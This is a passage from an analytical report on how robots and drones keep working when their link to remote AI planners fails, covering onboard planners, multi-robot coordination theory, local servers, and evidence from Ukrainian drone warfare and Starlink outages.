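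The size of the policy mattered more. With the same planner, a three-billion-parameter policy completed 52.4% of the long tasks and a one-billion-parameter version completed 41.3%. After extra training on simulated demonstrations, the smaller policy completed only 7.5%, probably because it became worse at following the planner's varied wording. Training an onboard policy too narrowly can therefore make a planner almost useless, whether the planner runs on the robot or elsewhere.

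The Gemini results don't show whether a small onboard planner would do as well as a data-center one, because Google doesn't disclose the models' sizes and even Flash-Lite may be too large for a robot. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to testing this, Hu and colleagues used a version of π0.5 as the policy and tried openly available Qwen3-VL planners with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, all of which would fit on a Thor. They succeeded 76.0%, 70.7% and 73.3% of the time, respectively, and chance could easily explain the differences.

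There are still two reasons for caution. The tasks were very short, involving at most a few objects in the main study and two in the Qwen study, with riddles such as "the drink you would pour over cereal" in place of the objects' names. Tasks this short give a planner little to remember or repair. Also, unless the paper notes otherwise, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scene descriptions that the planners received, so the smaller planners may have relied on a larger model for part of their work. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger planners could matter more for unfamiliar equipment, such as a new coffee machine.

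### Three substitutes for the planner

A developer who expects the link to fail can put a small planner on the robot, rely on a VLA that reasons for itself, or load a plan in advance. The table shows how each option would handle the planning.

| | Small onboard planner | VLA that reasons for itself | Plan loaded in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and ordering steps | From current images | From current images, best for short sequences | Finished before the link fails |
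| Remembering what is done | In a written record | In its recent reasoning | By its place in the list |
| Noticing failure | Yes, with errors | Sometimes | Only with a separate onboard check |
| Trying another way | If it can think of one | Simple recoveries | Only alternatives in the plan |
| Extra computation on the robot | Most | Some | Almost none |

These can be combined. A robot could follow a loaded plan and use a small model only to check each step.

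#### A small onboard planner

*LADDER* tested planners separately from robots by asking the planners questions about 145 scenes. The last column of the table is calculated with the formula for imperfect checking. It assumes 30 steps, a 90% success rate per attempt and one retry whenever the model recognizes that a step is unfinished.

| Model | Correct plan | Unfinished steps recognized | Finished steps recognized | Whole scene tracked correctly | Calculated 30-step success |
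|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 75.2% | 34.1% | 68.2% | 9.3% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.0% | 79.9% | 69.0% | 47.9% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91.0% | 84.8% | 76.2% | 58.2% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93.1% | 96.6% | 59.4% | 70.8% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7% | 86.4% | 71.1% | 53.2% | 51% |

Writing the plan was the easy part. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote plans about as well as Astra, and the 27-billion-parameter model was close to Astra on every measure in the table. The 2-billion-parameter model failed to recognize two thirds of the unfinished steps as unfinished, so a robot using it would often move on while the mug was still on the table.

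The calculated figures leave out the opposite mistake, which is judging a finished step to be unfinished. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this for about 41% of finished steps. Each such error sends the arm back to a mug that is already in the bin, which wastes time and can undo the work. The judgment may be easier to make from video than from single images. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 finds the moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second.

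Speed could be a bigger obstacle than accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B wrote an average of 1,904 tokens per question, most likely because it reasoned at length, while Astra wrote 203. At 4 bits per parameter, the Qwen model takes up 13.5 GB. If it uses all its parameters for each token, Thor can run it at no more than about 20 tokens per second, so an average answer would take at least 94 seconds. Checking once after each of 30 steps would add at least 47 minutes. Turning reasoning off would save most of that time, but Hu and colleagues tested two Gemini planners with and without reasoning, and both scored higher on long tasks with it. A mixture-of-experts model, or a small model trained to answer briefly, might be faster without lowering scores.

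#### A VLA that reasons for itself

When Gemini Robotics 1.5 works alone, it writes the next small step before moving. In one example from *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a humanoid was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The model next wrote that it would pick up the bottle with the left hand. It also switched from picking up a ball to bagging it without a separate model to confirm the grasp.

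Google DeepMind found that this reasoning clearly improved progress on multi-step tasks, such as sorting clothes by color. But the same VLA reached no more than 44% on the eight harder tasks. According to the report, it has more limited world knowledge and planning ability because it is a smaller model built mainly to produce actions.

*ProgVLA* (2026) describes long tasks as the area where compact models trail larger ones the most, and gives a compact VLA extra outputs that estimate its progress through the task. In real-robot tests with new instructions and objects, *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (2026) found that a system that added a planning layer to the VLA π0.5 did much better than π0.5 alone with the same training data. A VLA that handles a familiar sequence on its own may therefore still need a planner for a new one.

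#### A plan loaded in advance

The planner can also finish planning before the link fails. Some of the systems in *LADDER* come close to this. Their planner looked at the scene only once and wrote a list of steps. The robot moved to the next step whenever its gripper had closed and opened, even if the object had landed in the wrong place.

This system completed 21.7% of the tasks, compared with 25.0% when the planner checked every step and about 11% for the policy alone. The list by itself provided roughly three quarters of the planner's benefit, and a robot that lost its link just after receiving the list would have kept 0.87 of its competence. On one group of tasks, the robot started the list again when it reached the end, so it retried failed steps even though nothing had detected the failures.

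The ratio is so high partly because the policy was weak, and noticing a failure helps little if the next attempt also fails. With a better policy, a robot that checks its work should outperform one that doesn't by a wider margin, as in the arithmetic for 90% per step. The ratio is also high because nothing in the scenes moved by itself, so the list stayed correct.

Mars rovers show how much a robot can do with a plan loaded in advance, in a setting that suits it. Mars is on average 225 million kilometers from Earth, so a radio signal takes about 12 minutes each way and nobody can steer a rover in real time. According to NASA, human planners have for 28 years studied images and terrain data, marked a route with waypoints usually no more than 100 meters apart, and sent the plan to the rover to carry out.

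In December 2025, a data-center model did part of this work for the first time. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Anthropic's Claude models to choose waypoints for the rover Perseverance from orbital images and slope maps. They then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 values before sending anything. Perseverance drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10, over ground that Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes as a field of rocks.

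The planner could be any size because it didn't have to run on the rover. Perseverance still used its own software to choose its exact path between waypoints. If it had lost contact halfway through such a drive, the loss would probably have had no effect until the plan ran out.

Rocks on Mars stay where they are between the photograph used to plan a drive and the drive itself, and a rover that meets something unexpected can stop and wait for new instructions. A robot among people may have neither advantage. Its developer can add alternatives to the plan, such as moving on to the plates if no mugs are left. Two possible outcomes at each of 30 steps give more than a billion sequences, but for clearing a table, a rule to pick up any remaining item and check again covers most of them, provided the robot can recognize what remains.

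### How far small models trail the frontier

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reported in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that models small enough to run on one top gaming graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Thor has four times as much memory as that card but reads it at less than a sixth of the speed, so it could hold such a model but would run it more slowly.

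Newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts their lag behind the best closed models at four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. Many of these models are far too large to run on a robot, so four months is more of a lower limit on an onboard planner's lag than an estimate of it.

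Most of this evidence comes from general tests of language models. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune small models to particular benchmarks, in which case the lag in real use would be longer than measured. In a test closer to a robot's work, models reason about photographs of half-built furniture. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on that test.

The competence lost to a lag depends on how much models improved at the task in those months. The best furniture score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If the rise was steady, a model seven months behind would score about 44%, little more than half as much. A lag makes almost no difference for splitting a tabletop instruction into steps, because Qwen3.8-27B already does this about as well as Astra. It matters most for direct control of a robot's arms, where Astra succeeded 25 times as often as GPT-5.5 on the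 RoboDojo tasks.

For a robot in the field, the time since its last update adds to the lag. If its planner was nine months behind when the operator installed it a year ago, and it has not been updated since, the planner is 21 months behind the model that a connected robot could use today.

### Running a long test

Multiplying the results of short tests would have given a far too optimistic estimate in *LADDER*, so at least some attempts have to run to full length. Twenty half-hour attempts in each of two conditions take 20 hours, not counting the time to reset the table.

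The tester can learn more from each attempt by recording every step and the cause of every failure, using the three causes from Google's tests. A better onboard planner could restore much of the lost competence if disconnection mainly adds wrong plans, but not if most failures come from the policy in both conditions. The records also show whether failures bunch together.

The tester should also try cutting the link both before the planner has seen the table and a minute later. In the first case, the robot needs a substitute for everything the planner does, but in the second it may already hold a complete list. In some runs, a person should put a mug the robot has already cleared back on the table, to find out whether the robot checks the scene or only follows its list. The clock has to run throughout, so that 94 seconds of onboard reasoning count against the robot just as a slow answer from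 the data center would.

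## Coordination between robots, and the use of local servers

Two robots can clear a table faster than one if they don't both reach for the same mug. If a planner in a data center divides the work between them, they lose their coordinator when the connection fails. Robots can coordinate in other ways, though, and a computer in the same building may be able to run a planner as large as the one in the data center.

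### Three ways to coordinate

A central planner receives images or reports from every robot and tells each one what to do next. For example, it might give the mugs to one robot and the plates to another. If one robot gets stuck, the planner can give its work to another.

Robots can also send messages to each other. For example, one robot can signal that it is about to pick up a mug, so that a second robot picks up something else. No single computer needs to have all the information, but every robot needs onboard software that can choose a response to the messages.

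Some teams use no messages. Instead, the robots watch each other's movements or follow a plan they received earlier, such as one robot wiping the left half of a table and the other the right. A fixed plan doesn't adapt, so if the robot on the left breaks down, its half stays dirty.

The table shows which methods should survive the four conditions of disconnection.

| Condition | Central planner | Messages between robots | No messages |
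|---|---|---|---|
| Slow link | New assignments arrive late | Works | Works |
| Local server only | Works if the server holds a planner | Works | Works |
| Other robots only | Works if the robots can run the planner themselves | Works within radio range | Works |
| Complete isolation | Fails | Fails | Watching works while the robots can see each other; a plan works until events depart from it |

The column for messages assumes that they travel directly between the robots or through a nearby router. If they pass through a server on the internet, two robots standing a meter apart lose contact when the building's connection fails. *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the US Marines are looking at networks that avoid this dependence. The software company Ditto claims it can build such networks from whatever kinds of connection a customer already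 has.

### Two robots, one cart and two doors

Suppose two robots have to push a heavy cart out of a room with two doors. Each door is open half the time, independently of the other. The first robot can see only the left door and the second only the right, and they have to start pushing at the same moment. They fail if they push toward different doors or toward a shut one.

If the robots pool what they see, they succeed whenever at least one door is open, which is 75% of the time. Without messages, each has to follow a rule based on its own door. They could agree in advance always to go left, which works 50% of the time. Or each could head for its own door if that door is open and for the other door if it isn't. This also works 50% of the time, because they push in different directions whenever both doors are open.

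No pair of rules does better. To succeed whenever at least one door is open, the second robot would have to go left if both doors were open and right if only the right door was, but it can't see the left door.

If each door is open with probability $p$, the best possible success rates are

$$P_{\text{pooled}} = 1-(1-p)^2 \qquad\qquad P_{\text{separate}} = \max\{\,p,\ 2p(1-p)\,\}$$

| Chance that each door is open | Pooled | Separate | Retained competence |
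|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 42% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 99% | 90% | 0.91 |

Each robot sees and pushes as well as before, so the whole loss comes from not knowing what the other one sees. A very small signal can make up for it. If the second robot can wait a moment and watch, the first can push left when its door is open and right when it isn't, and the second can follow. They then succeed as often as if they had shared everything they saw. A one-word message would work just as well, so even a radio link far too weak for video can preserve most of a team's coordination on a task like this.

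Real tasks involve many such decisions, and each robot's best choice can depend on everything it has seen so far. Suppose that in every round each of two robots sees one of two things and then chooses between two actions. There are 16 possible pairs of rulebooks for one round, about 268 million for three rounds, and about 2 × 10³⁷ for five.

Robots that pool their observations avoid much of this difficulty, because they can work out the best joint action for one shared history at a time. With separate observations, the right action for the first robot depends on what the second would do in each situation it might be facing. A planner therefore has to compare complete policies, which specify what each robot does after every sequence of observations it might receive. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) similarly explains that a robot's own observations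 usually reveal too little for it to reason efficiently about the others.

### What the complexity result implies in practice

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) studied the problem of deciding whether any set of rulebooks reaches a given average score over a fixed number of steps. They proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more robots with separate, incomplete views. That makes it one of the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical method. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, which grows like $2^{2^n}$ with the size $n$ of the problem.

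With pooled observations, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is still hard, but exact methods need only exponential time.

The proof turns a puzzle about floor tiles into a problem for two robots. The puzzle is to decide whether given types of tile can cover an enormous square floor so that all neighboring tiles match. In the robot version, two squares are chosen at random, and each robot sees the position of one and names a tile for it. The robots lose a point if the two tiles couldn't belong to the same correct floor. They can be sure of never losing a point only if their rulebooks describe a complete, correct floor, so finding such rulebooks is at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

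Disconnected teams may still work well despite this result, which is about finding the best possible rulebooks in the worst case. A team may need only good rulebooks for an ordinary case. The result also assumes that one planner writes the rulebooks for all the robots beforehand. A data center could do that work before the link fails, and each robot would then only have to look up its next action.

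Bernstein and colleagues point out that if a task has no time limit, even a single robot with imperfect sensors faces a problem that no algorithm can solve in general. Engineers still build such robots, and *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) describes how researchers look for approximate solutions when a team's task has no time limit.

Some jobs are also much easier than the worst case. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem drops to NP-complete if neither robot's actions affect what the other sees or what happens around it, provided their combined views reveal the full situation. Two robots clearing separate rooms come close to this. If they also share a single goal and every action is penalized equally, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A shared goal alone doesn't make the problem easier, because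 the two robots with the cart have one and still need to know about each other's doors.

Messages help most when they are instant and free. In that case, a team does best by sharing every observation, according to a proof that *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* credits to Pynadath and Tambe. The robots can then plan as if they were one robot with all the team's sensors. The general problem in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), where a team must also decide what to communicate, is again NEXP-complete.

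The theory does support caution about adding up single-robot results. Two robots that each do well alone may fail together when disconnected, especially if they affect each other's work and see different things.

### Teamwork through a remote planner

Google DeepMind's two newest robot announcements present teamwork as an ability of the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2. Hansen and Xu describe different kinds of robots using it to communicate, hand work over to each other and finish jobs that one robot couldn't do alone. In their example, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 works with the Franka F3 Duo, a two-armed robot. Parada also lists multi-robot collaboration under ER 2 and covers the onboard policy, On-Device 2, separately.

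Neither announcement gives a success rate for the team or a result with the link cut. They also don't specify whether one copy of ER 2 directs both robots or each robot has its own copy and the two copies exchange messages. In either case, a team that depends on ER 2 could not coordinate if it lost its connection.

The robots might keep their individual skills but be unable to coordinate. If each had On-Device 2 on board, Apollo could finish picking up a box and the Duo could finish clearing a space for it. But if the link failed just before the handover, Apollo might stand holding the box while the Duo waited for an instruction to take it. On a task made up of handovers, the team's retained competence could be close to 0 even if each robot's own was close to 1.

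### Two humanoids and a bed

Figure has demonstrated teamwork without a remote planner. In its February 2025 video, two humanoids put away groceries while running identical copies of Helix on their own computers. Figure says they needed no separate training or assigned roles. Oitzman writes in *Figure humanoid robots use Helix VLA model to demonstrate household chores* (2025) that the robots worked independently until one needed to pass items to the other, and that they paused noticeably when they interacted.

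Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes a harder demonstration with the newer Helix-02. In under two minutes, two humanoids opened doors, hung up clothes, took out trash and made a bed together. According to Figure, they had no shared planner or coordinator and sent each other no messages. Each used its own cameras and predicted the other's next action from its movements. The comforter made this difficult because a pull on one side changes its shape on the other.

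If all of this ran on board, as Figure says it does in its newer robots, the same two robots should be able to make the bed without any outside connection. But Figure is describing its own product, and it doesn't give the number of attempts or a failure rate. The news site Index.vn reports that some experts suspect the robots depended on a carefully staged starting arrangement.

Making a bed also suits robots that coordinate by watching. Both can see the comforter and each other, so their observations overlap much more than in the cart example. This method would not work for two robots in separate rooms, because neither could see what the other was doing.

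It's also possible that the robots were mostly repeating a routine. They run the same policy, so if training taught them that one robot starts on each side of the bed, they could perform well together while hardly reacting to each other. To find out, a tester could hold one robot back for ten seconds or have it drop its corner of the comforter. The other robot should wait or help if it is reacting to its partner, and carry on if it is following a routine.

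### Robots underground

Robot teams worked with broken communications before developers began giving them large language models as planners. From 2018 to 2021, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Subterranean Challenge, in which robots searched tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves for backpacks, mannequins representing survivors, and other objects. Only one person per team could supervise the robots during a run. Rock blocks radio signals, so several teams had their robots drop small relays along the way to extend the network.

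Robots also explored beyond the reach of the relays, mapping and searching on their own. They then came back into range to deliver what they had found, since a discovery had no value until it reached the base station.

The challenge is good evidence that robot teams can divide up a search without a data center. It provides little evidence about jobs such as clearing a kitchen, because the robots mainly had to move, map and recognize objects from a known list. Robots searching different tunnels also rarely interfere with each other, so their problem is closer to the easier cases in the theory.

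### Testing a disconnected team

A tester should separately cut the robots' links to the data center, to any local server and to each other, because each link may support a different part of the coordination. The test should include one robot working alone for comparison.

Suppose one robot takes 20 minutes to clear a table, two connected robots take 11, and two disconnected robots take 16. The team's retained competence, measured by speed, is 11/16, or 0.69. If the disconnected pair took 20 minutes, the second robot would add no speed. Counting how often both robots reach for the same object, or wait for each other, would show why.

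### A large model without a data center

A team of robots that loses its connection to the data center may still be able to reach a large model on a local server. A trillion-parameter planner takes up 500 GB at 4 bits, which is too large for Thor. But a single server with eight B300 chips has more than 2,000 GB of memory and can be in the same building as the robots.

To run a model on a local server, the operator needs a copy of it. Companies usually offer their best models only through their own data centers, so a local server would normally run an open-weight model, a few months behind the best closed ones. Many open-weight models are too large for a robot's onboard computer but would fit on such a server, so a team of robots with a local server may have a much better planner than a team that relies on onboard computers. It would still lack web search and anything else that requires the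 internet.

Chiam and colleagues tested how many robots one B300 could serve. They used the video-predicting policy DreamZero, whose chunks last 1.6 seconds. DreamZero keeps the chip fully occupied with one request, and handling several together wouldn't save any time. The chip therefore served the robots one after another, which sets a limit on their number $N$:

$$N \leq \frac{1.6\ \text{s}}{t_{\text{model}}}$$

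For seven robots, the average computing time $t_{\text{model}}$ can be at most 0.23 seconds. The actual limit can be lower because requests sometimes arrive together and queue. In the test, the B300 could serve at most seven robots. With seven, 99% of requests took no more than 1.16 seconds, and no chunk arrived too late.

Several assumptions make this result weaker than it sounds:

- Chiam and colleagues assumed a 10-millisecond round trip to a server near the robots, and they don't mention connecting any physical robots.
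- They sped up DreamZero by using a single refinement step for each chunk, without the retraining that normally goes with it. They did not check whether the robots would still succeed at their tasks.
- They treat 1.16 seconds as effectively the worst case. But seven robots need about 15,750 chunks an hour, so around 160 requests an hour could take longer.

A response time of over a second is also too slow for robots that have to react to moving objects.

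The test used a policy. A local planner could probably support more robots, because a robot needs a new step much less often than a new chunk of movement, and language models can process several requests together efficiently. According to Chiam and colleagues, ordinary VLAs can do this too. They also calculate that when more than about seven robots share a data-center chip, the system uses a smaller amount of advanced silicon per robot than if each had its own Thor. If shortages of chips and memory push developers toward shared servers, more robots will depend on them.

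### Scout AI's vehicles and drones

The defense company Scout AI has shown a system in which a large model directs several smaller ones. Scout AI (2026) describes a demonstration in central California in which its Fury Orchestrator controlled a ground vehicle and several drones. A commander entered a goal in ordinary language. The orchestrator wrote a plan, waited for the commander's approval and then gave each machine its task in words. It also monitored the machines' video and position data, and when one drone found the target vehicle, the orchestrator redirected the others.

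Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that the planning model has more than 100 billion parameters and that the vehicle and drones ran models with around 10 billion. A drone destroyed the target, an unarmed truck. According to Jacobs, no human intervened in real time, while Scout AI says a human operator stayed in the loop. Both can be true if the commander approved the plan and then watched without intervening. Scout AI expected the system to need at least another year of development before deployment.

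Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, writes that the large model can run in a secure cloud or on an on-site computer with no outside connection. Sacra gives no source, but the claim is plausible because 100 billion parameters at 4 bits each take up 50 GB, which fits on a single workstation card or even on a Thor. None of these accounts specifies where the model ran during the demonstration.

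Scout AI claims that the system works with degraded communications, but its announcement doesn't describe a test of this. An on-site computer would protect the team against losing the internet, but not against losing the radio link between that computer and the vehicles. If that link failed, the machines would have only their own models and their last tasks. A drone that had already received a task might complete it, but the orchestrator could no longer redirect the others when one of them found something. An assessor therefore needs to know which link has failed and which models are on board.

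### Power, cooling and radio range

Local servers range from a robot computer in a vehicle to a liquid-cooled machine that needs its own electrical supply. The table's power figures for the B300, a Blackwell-generation chip, use the 1.2 to 1.4 kW that Chiam and colleagues give for one Blackwell chip. These figures exclude the rest of the server and its cooling.

| Hardware | Power | Memory | Largest planner at 4 bits, before other uses of memory |
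|---|---|---|---|
| Thor | Up to 130 W | 128 GB | About 250 billion parameters |
| Workstation card | Up to 300 W | 96 GB | About 190 billion |
| One B300 | 1.2–1.4 kW | Roughly 280 GB | About 550 billion |
| Eight B300s | 9.6–11.2 kW | Over 2,000 GB | Over 4 trillion |

The first two could run in a car. Eight B300s produce about as much heat as seven electric space heaters, and a van with a 75 kWh battery could power the chips alone for about seven hours. A building can supply this much power continuously if the local grid is working or the building has a generator. A disaster may therefore cut the server's power and the internet connection at the same time.

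Robots could in principle combine their own computers instead. Seven Thors, each with 78 GB of memory left over from its other functions, could together hold a trillion-parameter model. If the model used 30 billion parameters per token, reading them would take about 55 milliseconds. Passing the intermediate results around the seven robots at 5 milliseconds per hop would add 35 milliseconds. The model could then generate at most 11 tokens per second, so a 500-token plan would take about 45 seconds. That might be fast enough for some jobs, but the planner would stop whenever one of the seven robots moved out of range.

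The radio link limits how far robots can work from a local server, and the limit depends on what the server does for them. Pohland and colleagues needed about 12 megabits per second to send compressed video from three cameras to a remote policy, so seven robots would need 84. A planner that receives one 200-kilobyte image from each robot every five seconds needs only about 2 megabits per second for all seven. A weaker signal can carry less data, so robots with onboard policies can usually work farther from their server than robots whose policies run on it.

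The hardest part is sending data from the robot to the server. Chiam and colleagues point out that mobile chips have traditionally favored downloads, while a robot has to upload images continuously. The robot's own body can block the signal, and switching from one Wi-Fi access point to another can briefly interrupt an otherwise fast link. A test with one robot standing beside the server would miss these problems, so the whole team should be moving and transmitting during tests, including at the edge of its working area.

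### When every robot depends on one server

A shared server also means that one failure can leave the whole team without a planner. Suppose any planning computer has a 5% chance of failing during a shift. If ten robots each carry their own, an average of 0.5 robots per shift lose their planner, and the others can take over their work. If all ten share one server, the average is the same, but all ten lose their planner at once, in an average of one shift out of 20.

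A second server could take over when the first one fails. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.25% of shifts. But two servers in the same room share a power supply and often a network, so one fault can stop both. Onboard fallbacks protect the team better, even if they are less capable. A robot with a small planner can continue simple work by itself, and a list of areas agreed in advance can stop the ten robots from all going to the same table.

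## What wartime loss of communications has shown

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of what happens when robots lose their links outside a test. Both sides jam radio signals, so drones regularly lose contact with their controllers. For nearly all of these drones, the controller is a human pilot rather than a data-center model. The evidence is still useful because drones in Ukraine now routinely finish one task on their own, and each army has had to keep fighting after suddenly losing satellite internet.

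### A strike that continued without its pilot

In Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, describes drones that can continue to a target when jamming cuts the link in the last kilometer. A person has usually already picked the target.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes how a Ukrainian pilot and his navigator tried to drive a Russian drone team out of some warehouses near the border. Russian jammers had stopped two earlier attempts with ordinary drones. This time the pilot flew a Bumblebee, a small four-rotor drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. After he and the navigator agreed on which building to hit, he switched the drone to automatic control. It lost its connection on the way down but kept going and exploded against an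 outer wall. It was unclear whether the explosion harmed anyone.

Drones with this ability are now common, but at the end of 2025 drones under full human control still far outnumbered them and caused most battlefield wounds.

### Hit rates with and without an autonomous final approach

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the best-known estimate. It puts the success rate at around 10 to 20% for drones that a pilot steers all the way and 70 to 80% for drones with autonomous navigation. Attacks that used to take eight or nine drones can therefore often succeed with one or two.

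Preliminary data from one brigade showed hit rates rising from 20% to 80% with The Fourth Law's module for the final approach, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). DroneXL (2026) traces a claimed direct-hit rate of over 70% for the Bumblebee to a sales pamphlet.

| Drones | Pilot steers to the end | Autonomous final approach | Who supplied the figures |
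|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian attack drones in general | 10–20% | 70–80% | Military and company interviewees |
| Drones with The Fourth Law's module | 20% | 80% | One brigade, preliminary data |
| Bumblebee | Not given | Over 70% | The maker's pamphlet |

The three figures agree, but they are not independent measurements. Bondar interviewed The Fourth Law's founder for her report, and companies that sell these systems gain from high numbers. She supports her range by reporting that several interviewees from different military organizations and companies considered it correct. An outsider can't check the range without records of individual flights, including the failures. The saving in drones is not separate confirmation, since a 12% hit rate implies about eight drones per hit and a 75% rate implies between one and two.

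The figures also compare two ways of attacking, not the same drone with and without a link, and there is evidence in the CSIS report that the link explains only part of the difference. According to the report, missions with small, cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching their video, usually succeed about 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots usually reach 30 to 50%.

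Suppose a pilot hits with probability $h$ when the link holds and always misses when it fails. If the link fails in a share $j$ of attacks, the overall hit rate is

$$P_{\text{hit}} = h\,(1-j)$$

If skilled pilots hit 40% of the time, $j$ can't be more than 60%, because $h$ can't exceed 1. Preventing every link failure would therefore multiply a pilot's hit rate by at most 2.5. The hit rate of ordinary pilots who face the same jamming would rise from 10–15% to at most 25–38%, still far below 70–80%. The rest of the increase may come from the software flying the last stretch better than an ordinary pilot does, which is plausible because operators also struggle with delayed video and moving targets. Units may also save their better drones for easier targets, or the people who supplied the figures may have been optimistic.

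Measuring retained competence would require comparing attacks in which the link failed after the pilot had chosen the target with attacks in which it held. None of these estimates separates the two. Using the skilled pilots' rate as the connected score would give a ratio of 1.4 to 2.7, but that would show only that software can beat a person steering over a bad connection.

### An official trial in September 2026

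RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that Ukraine's defense ministry and Brave1, the government's defense technology accelerator, have since tested products from seven companies under published conditions. Each drone had to fly two kilometers, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 meters away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass, and six companies did.

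This is better evidence than a sales pamphlet, because every company faced the same task and one of them failed. But it can't confirm a hit rate of 70 to 80%. A drone that hits with probability $p$ gets at least two hits in three attempts with probability

$$p^2(3-2p)$$

If every drone had a true hit rate of 60%, at least six of the seven companies would still pass almost a quarter of the time. At 50%, that would happen about 1 time in 16. The reported conditions also don't include jamming or a crew trying to avoid being hit, so combat could be much harder.

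Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* covers the same trial and reports that the number of AI-guided strikes has grown tenfold in 2026. That's good evidence that soldiers find the technology worth using, but not that it has become more accurate. The number would also grow tenfold if units received ten times as many of these drones.

A soldier named Bohdan, whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that the technology was still raw and worked badly on moving targets, such as a vehicle on rough ground. In the same article, Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, judges Russia's fiber-optic drones far more effective. These drones stay connected to their pilots through a cable, so they don't have to operate without a link.

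### What the Bumblebee could and couldn't do

Technicians who work with AI-enhanced weapons told The New York Times that these weapons are often "brittle", can do only a few things and hit less accurately than a skilled pilot would. They said many can fly only briefly because of short battery life. The technicians were describing AI-enhanced weapons in general, while Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says drones like the Bumblebee have short battery life and lower accuracy. Neither article gives a flight time in minutes, so an assessor can't estimate range or mission length from them.

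Drones can have high hit rates despite lower accuracy because the two can measure different things. The CSIS report says that drones with autonomous navigation usually land within a reasonable radius of the target, not on a particular point. A skilled pilot with a good link might fly through a window or strike the weakest part of a vehicle. The Bumblebee at the warehouse hit an outer wall. That counts as a hit, and the pilot expected the Russian team to move, but a commander who needed to destroy something inside might have considered it a failure.

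One hit also isn't always enough. *Ukranian Drones*, a longer text of the New York Times article, describes a heavily protected Russian vehicle that stopped only after a second Bumblebee struck it. At a 70% hit rate, two hits take almost three drones on average. The early Bumblebee also had no night camera, and a Russian analyst who studied one considered its weather protection inadequate. A Ukrainian pilot who had tested 15 drones of this type still rated it the best.

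In July 2026, the US Army tested a newer version, the Bumblebee V2, which has the harder job of finding small hostile drones by itself and ramming them. Operators and Army officials told Defense Daily (*Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do*) that the software was making progress but wasn't ready for production, though Janes reports that soldiers hit a drone with the V2 at a demonstration. Finding and catching a target in the air is a different problem from diving at a building, so this test is weak evidence about the first version's hit rate. It does show that software can be good enough to complete one kind of attack in combat while software for a related task still needs work.

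### The Starlink outage of July 2025

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, carries much of the Ukrainian army's communications, including video from drones. On the evening of July 24, 2025, it failed along the entire front. Protz (2025) reports in *Starlink back online overnight* that the outage lasted about two and a half hours and that SpaceX blamed a failure of its internal software.

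Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that during a global Starlink outage, crews had flown combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025). Another drone commander told reporters that his unit had postponed several missions, Polskie Radio reports.

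These adjustments took hours at most, because the crews used equipment they already had. The drawback was that a drone used for reconnaissance isn't available for a strike. Brovdi responded by urging the army to diversify its communications. Nobody appears to have published how many missions failed or how much less the crews achieved without video, so this outage doesn't provide even a rough ratio.

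A short outage can also understate how much units depend on communications, because they can postpone a mission for two hours without losing much. A two-week outage would have shown whether they could do the postponed work without communications.

### When Russian forces lost Starlink in February 2026

Russian forces had also come to depend on illicitly obtained Starlink terminals. Euromaidan Press (2026) cites an assessment that by the end of 2025 these terminals supported almost all of their frontline coordination and the live control of several kinds of strike drone. According to Kolomychenko (2026), SpaceX agreed with Ukraine at the start of February to deactivate terminals in the country that were not registered with the authorities. Ukrainian forces could keep using theirs.

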